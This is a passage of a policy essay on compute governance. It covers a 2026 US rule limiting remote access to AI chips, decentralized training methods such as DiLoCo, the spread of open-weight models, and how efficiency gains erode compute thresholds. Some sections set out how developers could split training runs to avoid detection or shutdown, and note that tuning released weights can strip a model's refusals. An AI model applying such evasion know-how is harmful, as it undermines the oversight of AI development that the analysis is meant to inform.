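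An operator cannot get under the limit by splitting chips between buildings, because the count covers all "linked data centers". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes these as facilities whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them. The law firm also notes that the rule is unclear about whether an operator must add up the chips rented by unrelated customers. For example, if ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in the same building, together they are over the limit, but each is far below it.

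In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. A server maker with an order from a data center in Japan, for example, has to obtain information about how the data center checks its own customers and whether anyone in China or another listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. According to National Law Review, the ownership test is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule by reorganizing or spinning off a subsidiary. If the data center can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

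The duty also extends to the customer's customers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the license requirement can apply when a data center serves a company from an unrestricted country that is training, helping to train, or merely providing a model for a Chinese company. A French company that rents chips in Japan to run a model for clients in Shanghai could therefore bring the data center's operator under the rule. The operator's existing contract may not give it the right to ask who those clients are.

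Operators that already served such customers in significant volume got 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they wanted to continue. Applying by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant", but according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS probably means the 12 million units.

There is an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses which products or videos to show people online. The system must do nothing else, it can't generate new content, and the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. BIS says that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But the exception makes oversight harder, because an overseer has to know what the chips are doing, while checking the limit takes only a list of customers and a count of chips. The sensors and classifiers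 that researchers have tested were mostly trained to distinguish training from inference, which doesn't help much in telling a video recommender from a chatbot. BIS will presumably have to rely on what the customer tells the provider.

A separate part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these five countries higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need the license if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. A different license requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain approved companies, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

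The new limit does not apply to the large group of data centers in the United States. A chip installed in Virginia has not been exported, and National Law Review concludes that the text does not cover computing power rented from U.S. sites. The Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 proposal would have covered much of that business.

### What 758 chips can do

Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 989.5 × 16 gives a score of 15,832. The limit is therefore

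$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758 \text{ H100s}.$$

The number is smaller with newer hardware, where 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips or four racks of its GB300 system are enough to pass the limit.

Suppose a Chinese company rents 758 H100s and runs them at 40 percent of their peak speed of roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second. To train a model at the European Union's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP, it would need

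$$\frac{10^{25}}{758 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds},$$

or a little under 13 months. California's threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP would take more than ten years. The company might do better with 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs about twice as fast. The score doesn't change, because doubling the speed and halving the length of the numbers cancel out, but the EU threshold could in principle take between six and seven months.

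The limit is low enough that nobody could build a competitive frontier model within it on a single provider's chips, though it leaves room for research and modest services. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice as much each year without a license, but it counted chips shipped to a buyer, whereas the new limit counts the access that a data center gives to restricted companies. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and has now formally rescinded it.

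A low limit is also hard to check from outside. With their servers and cooling, 758 H100s draw about 1.1 megawatts, roughly a tenth as much as the smallest data center that satellites can reliably detect. They could also sit in a much larger building whose other customers are lawful, where satellite images couldn't distinguish them from the other chips. The government can enforce a limit this low only through the provider's records or reports from insiders.

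The rule's possible effect on large-scale renting is easier to see. If remote access supplied a quarter of China's compute, it came to about 700,000 H100 equivalents, based on ChinaTalk's very rough estimate of the total. To replace that with rentals that each stay under the limit, Chinese companies would need more than 900 separate data centers or linked groups, each with hundreds of chips to spare. They could find some, but that many contracts would be expensive to arrange and hard to keep quiet. An operator that connected several of these sites to train one model might also turn them into "linked data centers" and exceed the limit.

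### Whose law applies?

A rented chip can fall under the laws of the country where it is located, the provider's home country and the customer's country. The US government also claims jurisdiction over the chip for as long as it exists, based on the American technology in it. A year before the new rule, Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2025) warned that foreign companies that only host other people's servers could be liable because of their tenants, or even their tenants' tenants.

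The new rule makes that liability much more concrete. If a Thai operator lawfully receives its chips and two years later starts renting a large number of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer" that needs a license, even though the chips have not moved or changed owners. This applies even to operators that had no part in importing the chips, and to American companies' foreign data centers. It also covers chips built into foreign-made servers. Companies that ship chips without a license must in certain cases warn the recipient about these requirements, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

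It is unclear whether BIS has the power to regulate remote access to computing. In 2009 and again in 2014, it advised that a company providing computing capacity is not exporting anything, because it sends the user no goods, software or technology, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it has not become law. An opponent of the rule could fairly ask why BIS wanted Congress to give it a power it now says it has.

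BIS calls the rule a logical extension of existing controls. This seems reasonable for new shipments, because exporters have long had to ask what a buyer will do with sensitive goods. The demand on a foreign operator that already has its chips is easier to challenge, because the operator supplies its customers with a service.

BIS also maintains that the 2023 rule already required a license in some cases, such as when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data center's compute, and it wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the agency's claims about earlier deployments as contestable. These law firms advise the companies that would have to pay, so they are likely to look hard for weaknesses, but BIS's earlier advice is on record. Whatever a court might decide,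 this reinterpretation could make oversight harder in the short run, because the new rule depends on data centers handing over honest customer records. An operator has good reason to delay if its records would show three years of business that BIS now considers illegal.

The United States can fine a foreign company, refuse it more chips or forbid others to trade with it, but it can't send inspectors into a building in Johor without Malaysia's consent. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip controls. Malaysia's trade minister had already said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two figures could reveal chips that had gone elsewhere, but Malaysia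 would also need the operators' customer records to identify who was logging in from abroad.

### Small clouds and resellers

A large cloud company makes a fairly good gatekeeper. It has a compliance department, and because it has thousands of customers and plans to buy American chips for many years, losing its chip supply would hurt it far more than losing one Chinese client. A small provider may depend on one client for most of its revenue and may already have all the chips it ever intends to buy. The threat of future export restrictions does little to deter such a company, which can also close down and reopen under another name.

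American officials have investigated whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, helped Chinese companies get around the chip controls. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that the US government wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, and mentions an alleged Chinese spy linked to the company. None of this establishes that Megaspeed broke the law. If the suspicions were correct, the intermediary itself would have been part of the scheme, and requiring it to check its customers would have accomplished nothing.

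Resellers make it harder to tell who is using the computing power, even when everyone is honest. Each company in the chain normally knows only the next one. The building's owner knows the company that owns the servers, which knows the reseller, which knows its own client, who may be training the model for somebody else. A reseller may also have a legitimate reason to keep its customer list private, since the provider asking for it could use it to poach the customers. Each company has to rely on what the next one says, so a single false answer can make every record further up the chain wrong.

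The low limit makes these smaller companies matter more. By Epoch AI's count, 758 chips are about 0.004 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. The five companies that own most of the world's compute are easy to contact, but a Chinese company looking for 1,000 chips doesn't need to rent from them. A far higher limit, aimed only at the largest training runs, would give the government fewer providers to supervise but exempt many more customers.

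BIS uses the concentrated part of the chip supply chain to oversee the scattered part. Small clouds are numerous, but nearly all of them have to buy from a few chip designers and server makers, which must now see a cloud's customer checks before shipping to it. I suspect this clever arrangement will work best on growing companies that buy more chips every year. Its main defect is that the seller, who earns money from the sale, has to judge whether the buyer's answers are good enough. It also has much less effect on an operator that bought its chips before November 2026 and wants no more.

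The exception for American companies in the five added countries could leave BIS with fewer and better-known providers to deal with if customers move to those companies. An Indonesian cloud company now needs a license for its chips, while an American competitor in Indonesia needs only a supplier who files monthly reports. Chinese customers who can't get a license may instead turn to data centers that use Huawei's chips. BIS warned in May 2025 that using those chips anywhere risks breaking US export rules, but it has no American seller through whom to demand the customer records. In early December 2026 the rule was less than three weeks old, too new for anyone to have measured either effect.

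Even if perfectly enforced, the remote access rule would give an AI regulator only part of the information it needs, because it classifies customers by nationality and not by what they are building. A Canadian company with no Chinese clients could rent 100,000 H100s in Norway and exceed the EU's threshold in three days, and the rule would not require the company's provider to report it to anyone.

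## Can the training of large models be dispersed across many sites?

Large companies already train models across several distant data centers, and groups of strangers have trained much smaller ones over the ordinary internet. The strangers' largest model took about a thousandth of the compute of the largest known training run. But most plans to oversee compute assume that a powerful model needs a huge cluster in one place, and the strangers' methods make that less certain.

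### Why training has stayed in one place

Training has stayed in one place mainly because the chips have to exchange updates after every step. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says this happens several times a second. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, explain that conventional training software is therefore built for links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second with delays of a few millionths of a second. Internet connections typically carry hundreds of megabits per second, with delays thousands of times longer.

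The software is also designed for identical chips that rarely go offline. When one chip fails, all the others wait. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and Meta could cope because it owned the machines and had spares. If volunteers came and went every few minutes, the same software would be restarting almost continuously.

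Some arithmetic shows how much the slow connection matters. Consider a model with 70 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At 16 bits each they occupy 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. A one-gigabit line needs 1,120 seconds, about 19 minutes, to send them once. Suppose that each training step takes 40 seconds, roughly the pace of a recent internet project with a model of this size. If the sites exchange parameters after every step, the share of time they spend computing is

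$$\frac{40}{40 + 1{,}120} \approx 3\%.$$

If they exchange them only after every 500 steps, it is

$$\frac{500 \times 40}{500 \times 40 + 1{,}120} \approx 95\%.$$

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years over ordinary home connections if updates were exchanged at every step.

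### Training apart and averaging the changes

Exchanging less often has a cost, because copies of a model that train separately drift apart, and a crude average of them can be worse than any one copy. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo (for "distributed low-communication") that largely avoids this. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
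2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, from a few dozen to several hundred.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved from the starting copy.
4. The sites average these changes.
5. A second procedure applies the average to the shared model, and carries over some of the direction of earlier rounds so that the model does not lurch about.
6. Every site takes the new shared model, and the cycle repeats.

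If the shared weights are $\theta$, there are $M$ sites, and site $m$ ends its solo training with weights $\theta_m$, the average change is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\theta - \theta_m).$$

Subtracting $\Delta$ from $\theta$ would give the plain average of the sites' models. DiLoCo does better than that because of the direction carried over in step 5. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found that training this way on eight groups of chips worked as well as conventional training, with 500 times less communication.

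Later projects also send less in each exchange. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each contributor sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, heavily rounded, and saved whatever it left out to add to the next round. This cut the data sent by a factor of more than 146. With 20 contributors on ordinary internet connections, each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy about 94.5 percent of the time.

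Google has since removed most of the waiting. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each site trains at its own pace while a central program merges the changes from whichever sites are ready. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the new method did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for conventional training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports a real test in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The test used links of two to five gigabits per second, which data centers can often get without laying new cable.

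### One company, or none

These methods work for both distributed training, which one company coordinates, and decentralized training, which no single party controls. Kryś and colleagues give GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained across several data centers, as their example of distributed training.

Distributed training by a big company would probably do little harm to detection, though regulators would have more sites to visit. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a ten-gigawatt run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometers of dedicated fiber. The network would add less than 1 percent to the cost of building the data centers and at most five days to a 100-day training run. But the smallest site would draw 300 megawatts, thirty times the minimum that satellites can reliably spot, and digging trenches for the fiber would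 require permits. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get the power, because every extra link can fail and every extra state has its own permits.

The decentralized projects still have some central control. Kryś and colleagues point out that one server may do the averaging, or one organization may hand out the work and monitor the machines. INTELLECT-1 accepted only approved contributors. Covenant-72B was open to anyone, but a program called a validator scored contributions and decided which ones to include in each round. Of the roughly 24 contributors active at a time, it used the work of about 17.

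Pluralis-8B, the model that Avraham and colleagues trained with their Agora system, goes further in one respect, because each contributor held only one of seven slices of the model and so could not take the whole. But the company behind it, Pluralis Research, ran the gatekeeper that admitted machines and assigned their work, as well as the service that saved backup copies. A government that wanted to stop any of these runs would have known which organization to contact.

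### How good are the models?

The table compares models trained over the internet with two trained in conventional clusters. The FLOP figures use the standard rule of six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Lidin and colleagues measured the scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 percent.

| Model | Where it trained | Parameters | FLOP | MMLU score |
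|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet, approved contributors | 10 billion | $6 \times 10^{22}$ | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Internet, approved contributors | 40 billion | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet, open to anyone | 72 billion | $4.8 \times 10^{23}$ | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | One cluster | 65 billion | $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 70 billion | $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ | 65.6% |

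INTELLECT-1 did little better than guessing, and Consilience did no better than guessing, though that project was still under way. Covenant-72B is a real advance, roughly matching Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, with a bit more than half the compute, although it does somewhat worse on tests of common sense. This doesn't rule out a loss of quality from dispersed training, because Covenant's team had newer training data and finished with a selection of mathematics, code and instructions, which may have raised the exam score. Lidin and colleagues accept that the comparison is not controlled.

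Matching a 2023 model in 2026 also leaves dispersed training far behind the largest runs. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run with a public estimate, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, roughly a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. The true record is probably higher, since developers rarely publish these figures. At the training speed assumed earlier, SpaceX's Colossus 2 could do all of Covenant-72B's training computation in about 18 minutes. Covenant-72B used about 5% of the European Union's compute threshold and 0.5% of California's.

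Home computers are even further behind. Pluralis-8B, released in July 2026, is the better test of what they can do, because most of its 330 contributing machines had consumer graphics chips. Training the 8.6-billion-parameter model took 40 days and about $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Avraham and colleagues report that the run was 63 percent as efficient as a conventional H100 cluster and that the model was nearly as good as one trained centrally. This is impressive engineering, given that machines left the run 607 times, but about 20 H100s, running at the 40 percent of peak speed assumed earlier, could have done the same arithmetic in the same time.

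### Will the gap close?

Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Recent growth looks slower. The INTELLECT-1 report appeared in December 2024, and Covenant-72B, eight times larger, followed in March 2026, a growth rate of roughly fivefold a year. At that pace the gap would not close, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

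The number of willing contributors also limits dispersed training. The largest volunteer computing project so far is Folding@home, which simulates proteins for medical research. Epoch AI calculates that at its peak it could in principle have performed about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 100 days, enough to cross the EU's threshold but not California's. The real figure would be lower, because simulating proteins differs from training a model. Paying contributors might attract more machines than relying on volunteers. The equipment used to mine Bitcoin is worth around $30 billion, about the price of a gigawatt AI data center. Epoch AI thinks training over the internet could grow to between 30 and 3,000 times its level at the end of 2025 but is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

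Efficiency also falls as the number of sites grows. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured the error in predicting unseen text for models trained as one, two, four or eight copies. With eight copies, the error was 3.9 percent higher than with conventional training for a tiny model of 35 million parameters, but only 1.1 percent higher for a model of 2.4 billion. With two copies, the larger model's error was very slightly lower than with conventional training.

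A difference of 1 percent matters because developers have to add a lot of compute to reduce the error a little. Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight is like losing a third of the compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much to compensate. If every further eightfold increase multiplied the compute needed by 1.5 again, 10,000 copies would need about six times as much as one copy. Charles and colleagues tested no more than eight copies, so the figure for 10,000 is little better than a guess.

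These results suggest that large companies gain the most from dispersed training. The method works best for companies like Google that train big models at a handful of sites, and worst for volunteers training small models across thousands of sites. Google also has old and idle chips in many places. In one of its experiments with a small model, borrowing spare chips for part of a run cut the training time by 38 percent with no clear loss of quality. Kryś and colleagues add that a big company can quickly copy any improvement volunteers make, and can better afford the fast memory that makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. Even Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used a centralized setup for its later and larger INTELLECT-3.

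### What could an overseer lose?

Kryś and colleagues worry that dispersed training will spread advanced capabilities to more people, make training harder to detect and to shut down, and let developers divide a run to stay below a threshold. The evidence is stronger for some of these worries than for others.

Capabilities may spread soonest through the later stages of training. In reinforcement learning, most machines only generate attempts at tasks and send them in, so they don't need a fast connection. A single high-end desktop computer can run some very large models. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used hundreds of machines in this way, though the volunteers were improving an open-weight model of 32 billion parameters that someone else had already trained.

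Training projects that recruit strangers are easy to detect because they have to advertise. Covenant-72B coordinated its contributors through a public blockchain, which let its developers count at least 70 of them, and Pluralis ran a public dashboard. A regulator may not learn the name or address of every contributor, but it can hardly miss the run. Someone who wanted to train a model in secret would do better to own or rent all the machines, which would still be distributed training, but with a single responsible party for the regulator to find.

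Full decentralization would matter most when someone tried to shut down a run. Covenant-72B's contributors needed the validator and exchanged their updates through one company's online storage service, so an order to that company or to whoever ran the validator would probably have interrupted the run. But the developers published intermediate versions of the model, and anyone with enough chips could have resumed from the latest one. If the machines coordinated and checked each other's work without a center, there would be no obvious place to intervene. Kryś and colleagues note that several projects aim to work this way, and that people in the field recognize the lack of an off switch as a problem but have no clear solution.

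Dividing a training run resembles "structuring" in banking, where a customer splits a large deposit into small ones to avoid a report. A developer could rent from several cloud providers so that none of them sees an unusually large customer. The developer would have the same legal duties but be less likely to get caught violating them. The new US export rule addresses this by counting "linked data centers" together, but only for customers from restricted countries. Kryś and colleagues think providers might recognize a divided run from the traffic between its parts if they shared information with each other, which would be awkward for competitors. They are unsure how likely anyone is to divide a run this way.

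In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) models a well-funded developer who disperses a training run to escape notice. Rahman concludes that such a developer could exceed the existing legal thresholds, though at a higher cost than in a single cluster.

### Registries, informers and inspections

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors strict international limits on AI. Rahman does not conclude that such limits are hopeless, and prefers remedies that rely more on tracking chips and the people who maintain them than on monitoring buildings.

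A chip registry would require owners to report when they acquire, sell or scrap an AI chip. Dispersed training wastes some compute, so a developer who uses it needs more chips, which gives regulators more chances to notice the purchases. The location checks described earlier would make entries harder to fake, and a large group of chips that stopped reporting would be suspicious. But chips already in use mostly lack these features and will be around for years. A registry of AI chips would also omit the gaming hardware that trained Pluralis-8B, which seems tolerable while such networks have only the computing power of 20 H100s. Keeping the list complete may be the harder problem, as it was with Victorian workshops, especially since chips are much easier to move.

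Whistleblower programs should work better when training is spread across more sites, because each site needs people to install and repair its machines. A larger team is more likely to include somebody who talks, as in Kleven and colleagues' model of tax fraud. But a technician who looks after a few racks in a rented room may not know what they are for. A reward might encourage technicians to find out. The US financial regulator pays informers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties, and the Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports. Rahman would extend the idea to unauthorized training runs, but expects it to achieve little against a foreign government, whose employees are hard to reach and even harder to protect.

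Inspectors could follow up such leads with visits at short notice. Rahman cites the precedent of nuclear arms control, in which the United States and Russia agreed to 18 inspections a year of each other's sites. Finding one site can help inspectors find the others, because the sites have to exchange updates. But Rahman advises inspectors to coordinate their visits to suspected sites, because the newest training methods are designed to survive the loss of a site. Closing one of eight equal sites slows a training run by about an eighth, whereas a run housed on a single campus stops when its power is cut.

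## What oversight remains once a model can be copied and run anywhere?

An inspector at the data center where a model is trained cannot follow its copies. Excise officers could control beer at the brewery because each additional barrel had to be brewed, but a trained model is a file, and any copy can be used to make more. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. At the training speed assumed earlier, that is about 1,900 H100s running for 90 days. Kimi K2.5's much larger successor, Kimi K3, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, so anyone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about three and a half hours.

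The ease of copying a model matters less while the developer keeps the weights to itself. Users then send their requests to computers that the developer owns or rents. The developer can record those requests, refuse some of them, close an account, or withdraw the model altogether, and a government that wants any of this done has one company to approach. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these powers over every copy that others run. It can release a safer version later, but it can't make anybody install it. People who have the weights can also train the model a little further, which may be enough to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. If the weights are stolen, the developer loses the same control over the stolen copies and may not know it.

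Publication does make testing easier, since a regulator can download an open-weight model and test it without asking the developer for anything. But if the tests reveal problems, the regulator can no longer do much about them, so testing is most useful before publication.

### How good are the models that anyone can download?

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it matched a score the best public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that this was slightly wider than in October 2025.

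These figures probably make open models look better than they are relative to closed ones, because they leave out any models that closed developers have built but not released. Luck may bias the figures in the other direction. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to reach a given score has often scored slightly above its true ability by chance, which could favor closed models if testers run more of them.

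The best open-weight models don't run on home computers. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, lists 64 or more AI chips for running Kimi K3 as a service, although other software can run it on eight recent Nvidia chips. In Mozilla's figures for September 2026, reported by Tom's Hardware, the leading model overall scored about 63 on an index. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points lower than the leader, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points lower. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate these gaps.

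In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real delay may be somewhat longer, since small models are more likely to be tuned to the tests. The measurement is also more than a year old.

*What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (Lasn, November 2026) describes an informal trial in which Lasn ran three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 from files on a laptop. This requires no internet connection or account, and none of the work passed through a company that could have noticed it. Each model passed between 80 and 84 of the 87 checks that all three completed, which were mostly routine jobs such as writing short programs and pulling facts out of text. The smallest did worse at jobs that demand precision.

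### Open weights on other people's chips

Many people who use open-weight models rent access from a company that runs the model in a data center, rather than downloading it themselves. The company can keep records and close accounts, just as the developer of a closed model can. Demand for such hosts will probably grow, since Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Kimi K3 and another recent open-weight model can do many of the coding jobs that customers pay Anthropic for.

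Mozilla estimated in July 2026 that open models accounted for about a third of AI use and 4 percent of the revenue. Its evidence includes traffic through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hosted models, so presumably much of this use also ran in data centers. The share of all AI use that runs in large data centers is hard to estimate, because nobody has to report what runs on a laptop. But enough open-model use is hosted to be worth overseeing.

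Some arithmetic shows why a popular service needs a cluster and a single user doesn't. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose somebody has a model with 70 billion parameters produce 100,000 tokens, a long session of work:

$$2 \times 70 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{5} = 1.4 \times 10^{16} \text{ FLOP}.$$

At 40 percent of its peak speed, an H100 could do this arithmetic in 35 seconds. In practice it would take much longer, because a chip serving one person spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, but one or two chips would still be enough. If ten million people did the same every day, the service would need about 4,000 H100s running around the clock, and more at busy times. Those 4,000 chips would draw only about 6 megawatts, so satellite images might not reveal them, but a service with ten million daily users would be hard to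 overlook.

So oversight of large clusters and hosts can still help against harms that require a lot of output, such as running thousands of AI agents that attack computer networks. It helps much less against a person who needs a few good answers about how to make a pathogen, the case that worried Sastry and colleagues.

### How efficiency wears away a threshold

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of $r$ each year, a capability that takes $C_0$ FLOP today will take

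$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{r^{t}}$$

after $t$ years. Policy papers have often assumed a threefold fall. At that rate, a model that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today would take $10^{26}/3^4$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$, in four years.

More recent estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses that the fall is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table applies these rates to a model that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP today.

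| Yearly fall | FLOP needed after four years | H100s needed for a 90-day run | Time until it falls to the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 2,000 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 400 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | $10^{22}$ | 3 | 1 year |
| 50-fold | $1.6 \times 10^{19}$ | 1, for 11 hours | 7 months |

At the tenfold rate, a model that now needs a 45-megawatt site would in four years need less compute than contributors, mostly using consumer chips, put into Pluralis-8B. The last row is hard to believe and mainly shows the risk of extending such a rate for four years. Ho has doubts even about the tenfold rate, which would imply a millionfold gain in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two models with fairly similar designs.

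Other estimates leave the figure uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds a median of about tenfold, but its cases range from twofold to 400-fold, and it calls the method quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, where Rahman works, gets 16-fold or 60-fold depending on how it averages the data.

Models have already slipped under the EU threshold in this way. OpenAI used about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train GPT-4, which is above the threshold, and the version of March 2023 scores 126 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Kimi K2.5 took little more than a quarter as much compute, which is below the threshold, and scores 148. Grok 4, released in July 2025, scores 147, although Epoch AI's admittedly speculative estimate of its training compute is 86 times that of Kimi K2.5. (Grok 4 was unusually expensive for its score,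 so this pair exaggerates the general trend.)

Small developers may gain less from all this than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the most important improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but the gain for very small runs could be only twentyfold. However, the experiments were tiny, and the results for large runs are extrapolations.

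Ho thinks better training data, rather than better algorithms, may explain most of the gain. Some of that data comes from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. In an early example, the small model kept 97 percent of the large model's abilities using 3 percent of the compute, but somebody has to train the large model first.

A fixed threshold also covers more models each year, including some that are nowhere near the frontier, because the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to $10^{26}$ FLOP for this reason, and notes that the AI Act allows changes but has no formula for them. Raising the threshold would exempt ordinary models, but also a model like GPT-5, which took about $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP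 to train by Epoch AI's estimate. Regulators would have to keep raising the threshold to cover only the largest runs, even though covering a particular dangerous ability requires lowering it over time.

### Capability added after training

A count of training compute also leaves out what users do with the finished model. They can have it write out long private reasoning before it answers, or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such methods as further increasing capability after training.

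More computation doesn't always help. When Lasn let the smallest Gemma model make notes first, it answered all eight database questions correctly instead of five. But when the largest model made notes first, it wrote only five working functions out of ten instead of all ten, and took 14 minutes instead of 51 seconds.

Safety tests are of limited use to regulators because they apply only to the amount of computation the testers used. Someone determined may use a hundred times as much on one question, and the cost of doing so is falling quickly. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given level of performance drops about 13-fold a year. But if the most dangerous uses need enormous amounts of inference, the people attempting them will need a cluster and will be easier to notice.

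### Should the law count something else?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that current compute thresholds are shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Kimi K2.5 is good evidence for this view. Defenders of thresholds can answer that regulators use them only to choose which models to test, and that a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. That is a fair defense of using thresholds to choose among the big developers' models, but it doesn't justify treating every model below the threshold as safe.

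One alternative is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures and proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not pass each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's figures, though he also sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

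Measuring a model's pretraining loss would capture efficiency gains that a count of FLOP misses. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of later reinforcement learning. The blogger Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5.2 scores 154, so a limit on loss alone would have missed nearly all of that progress.

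Results also depend on the text a developer uses for the measurement and how its model splits words into tokens, so two companies' figures are hard to compare. The proposal could work among a handful of developers who trust each other's numbers, but it would be much harder to apply to hundreds of small developers.

### A few months' warning

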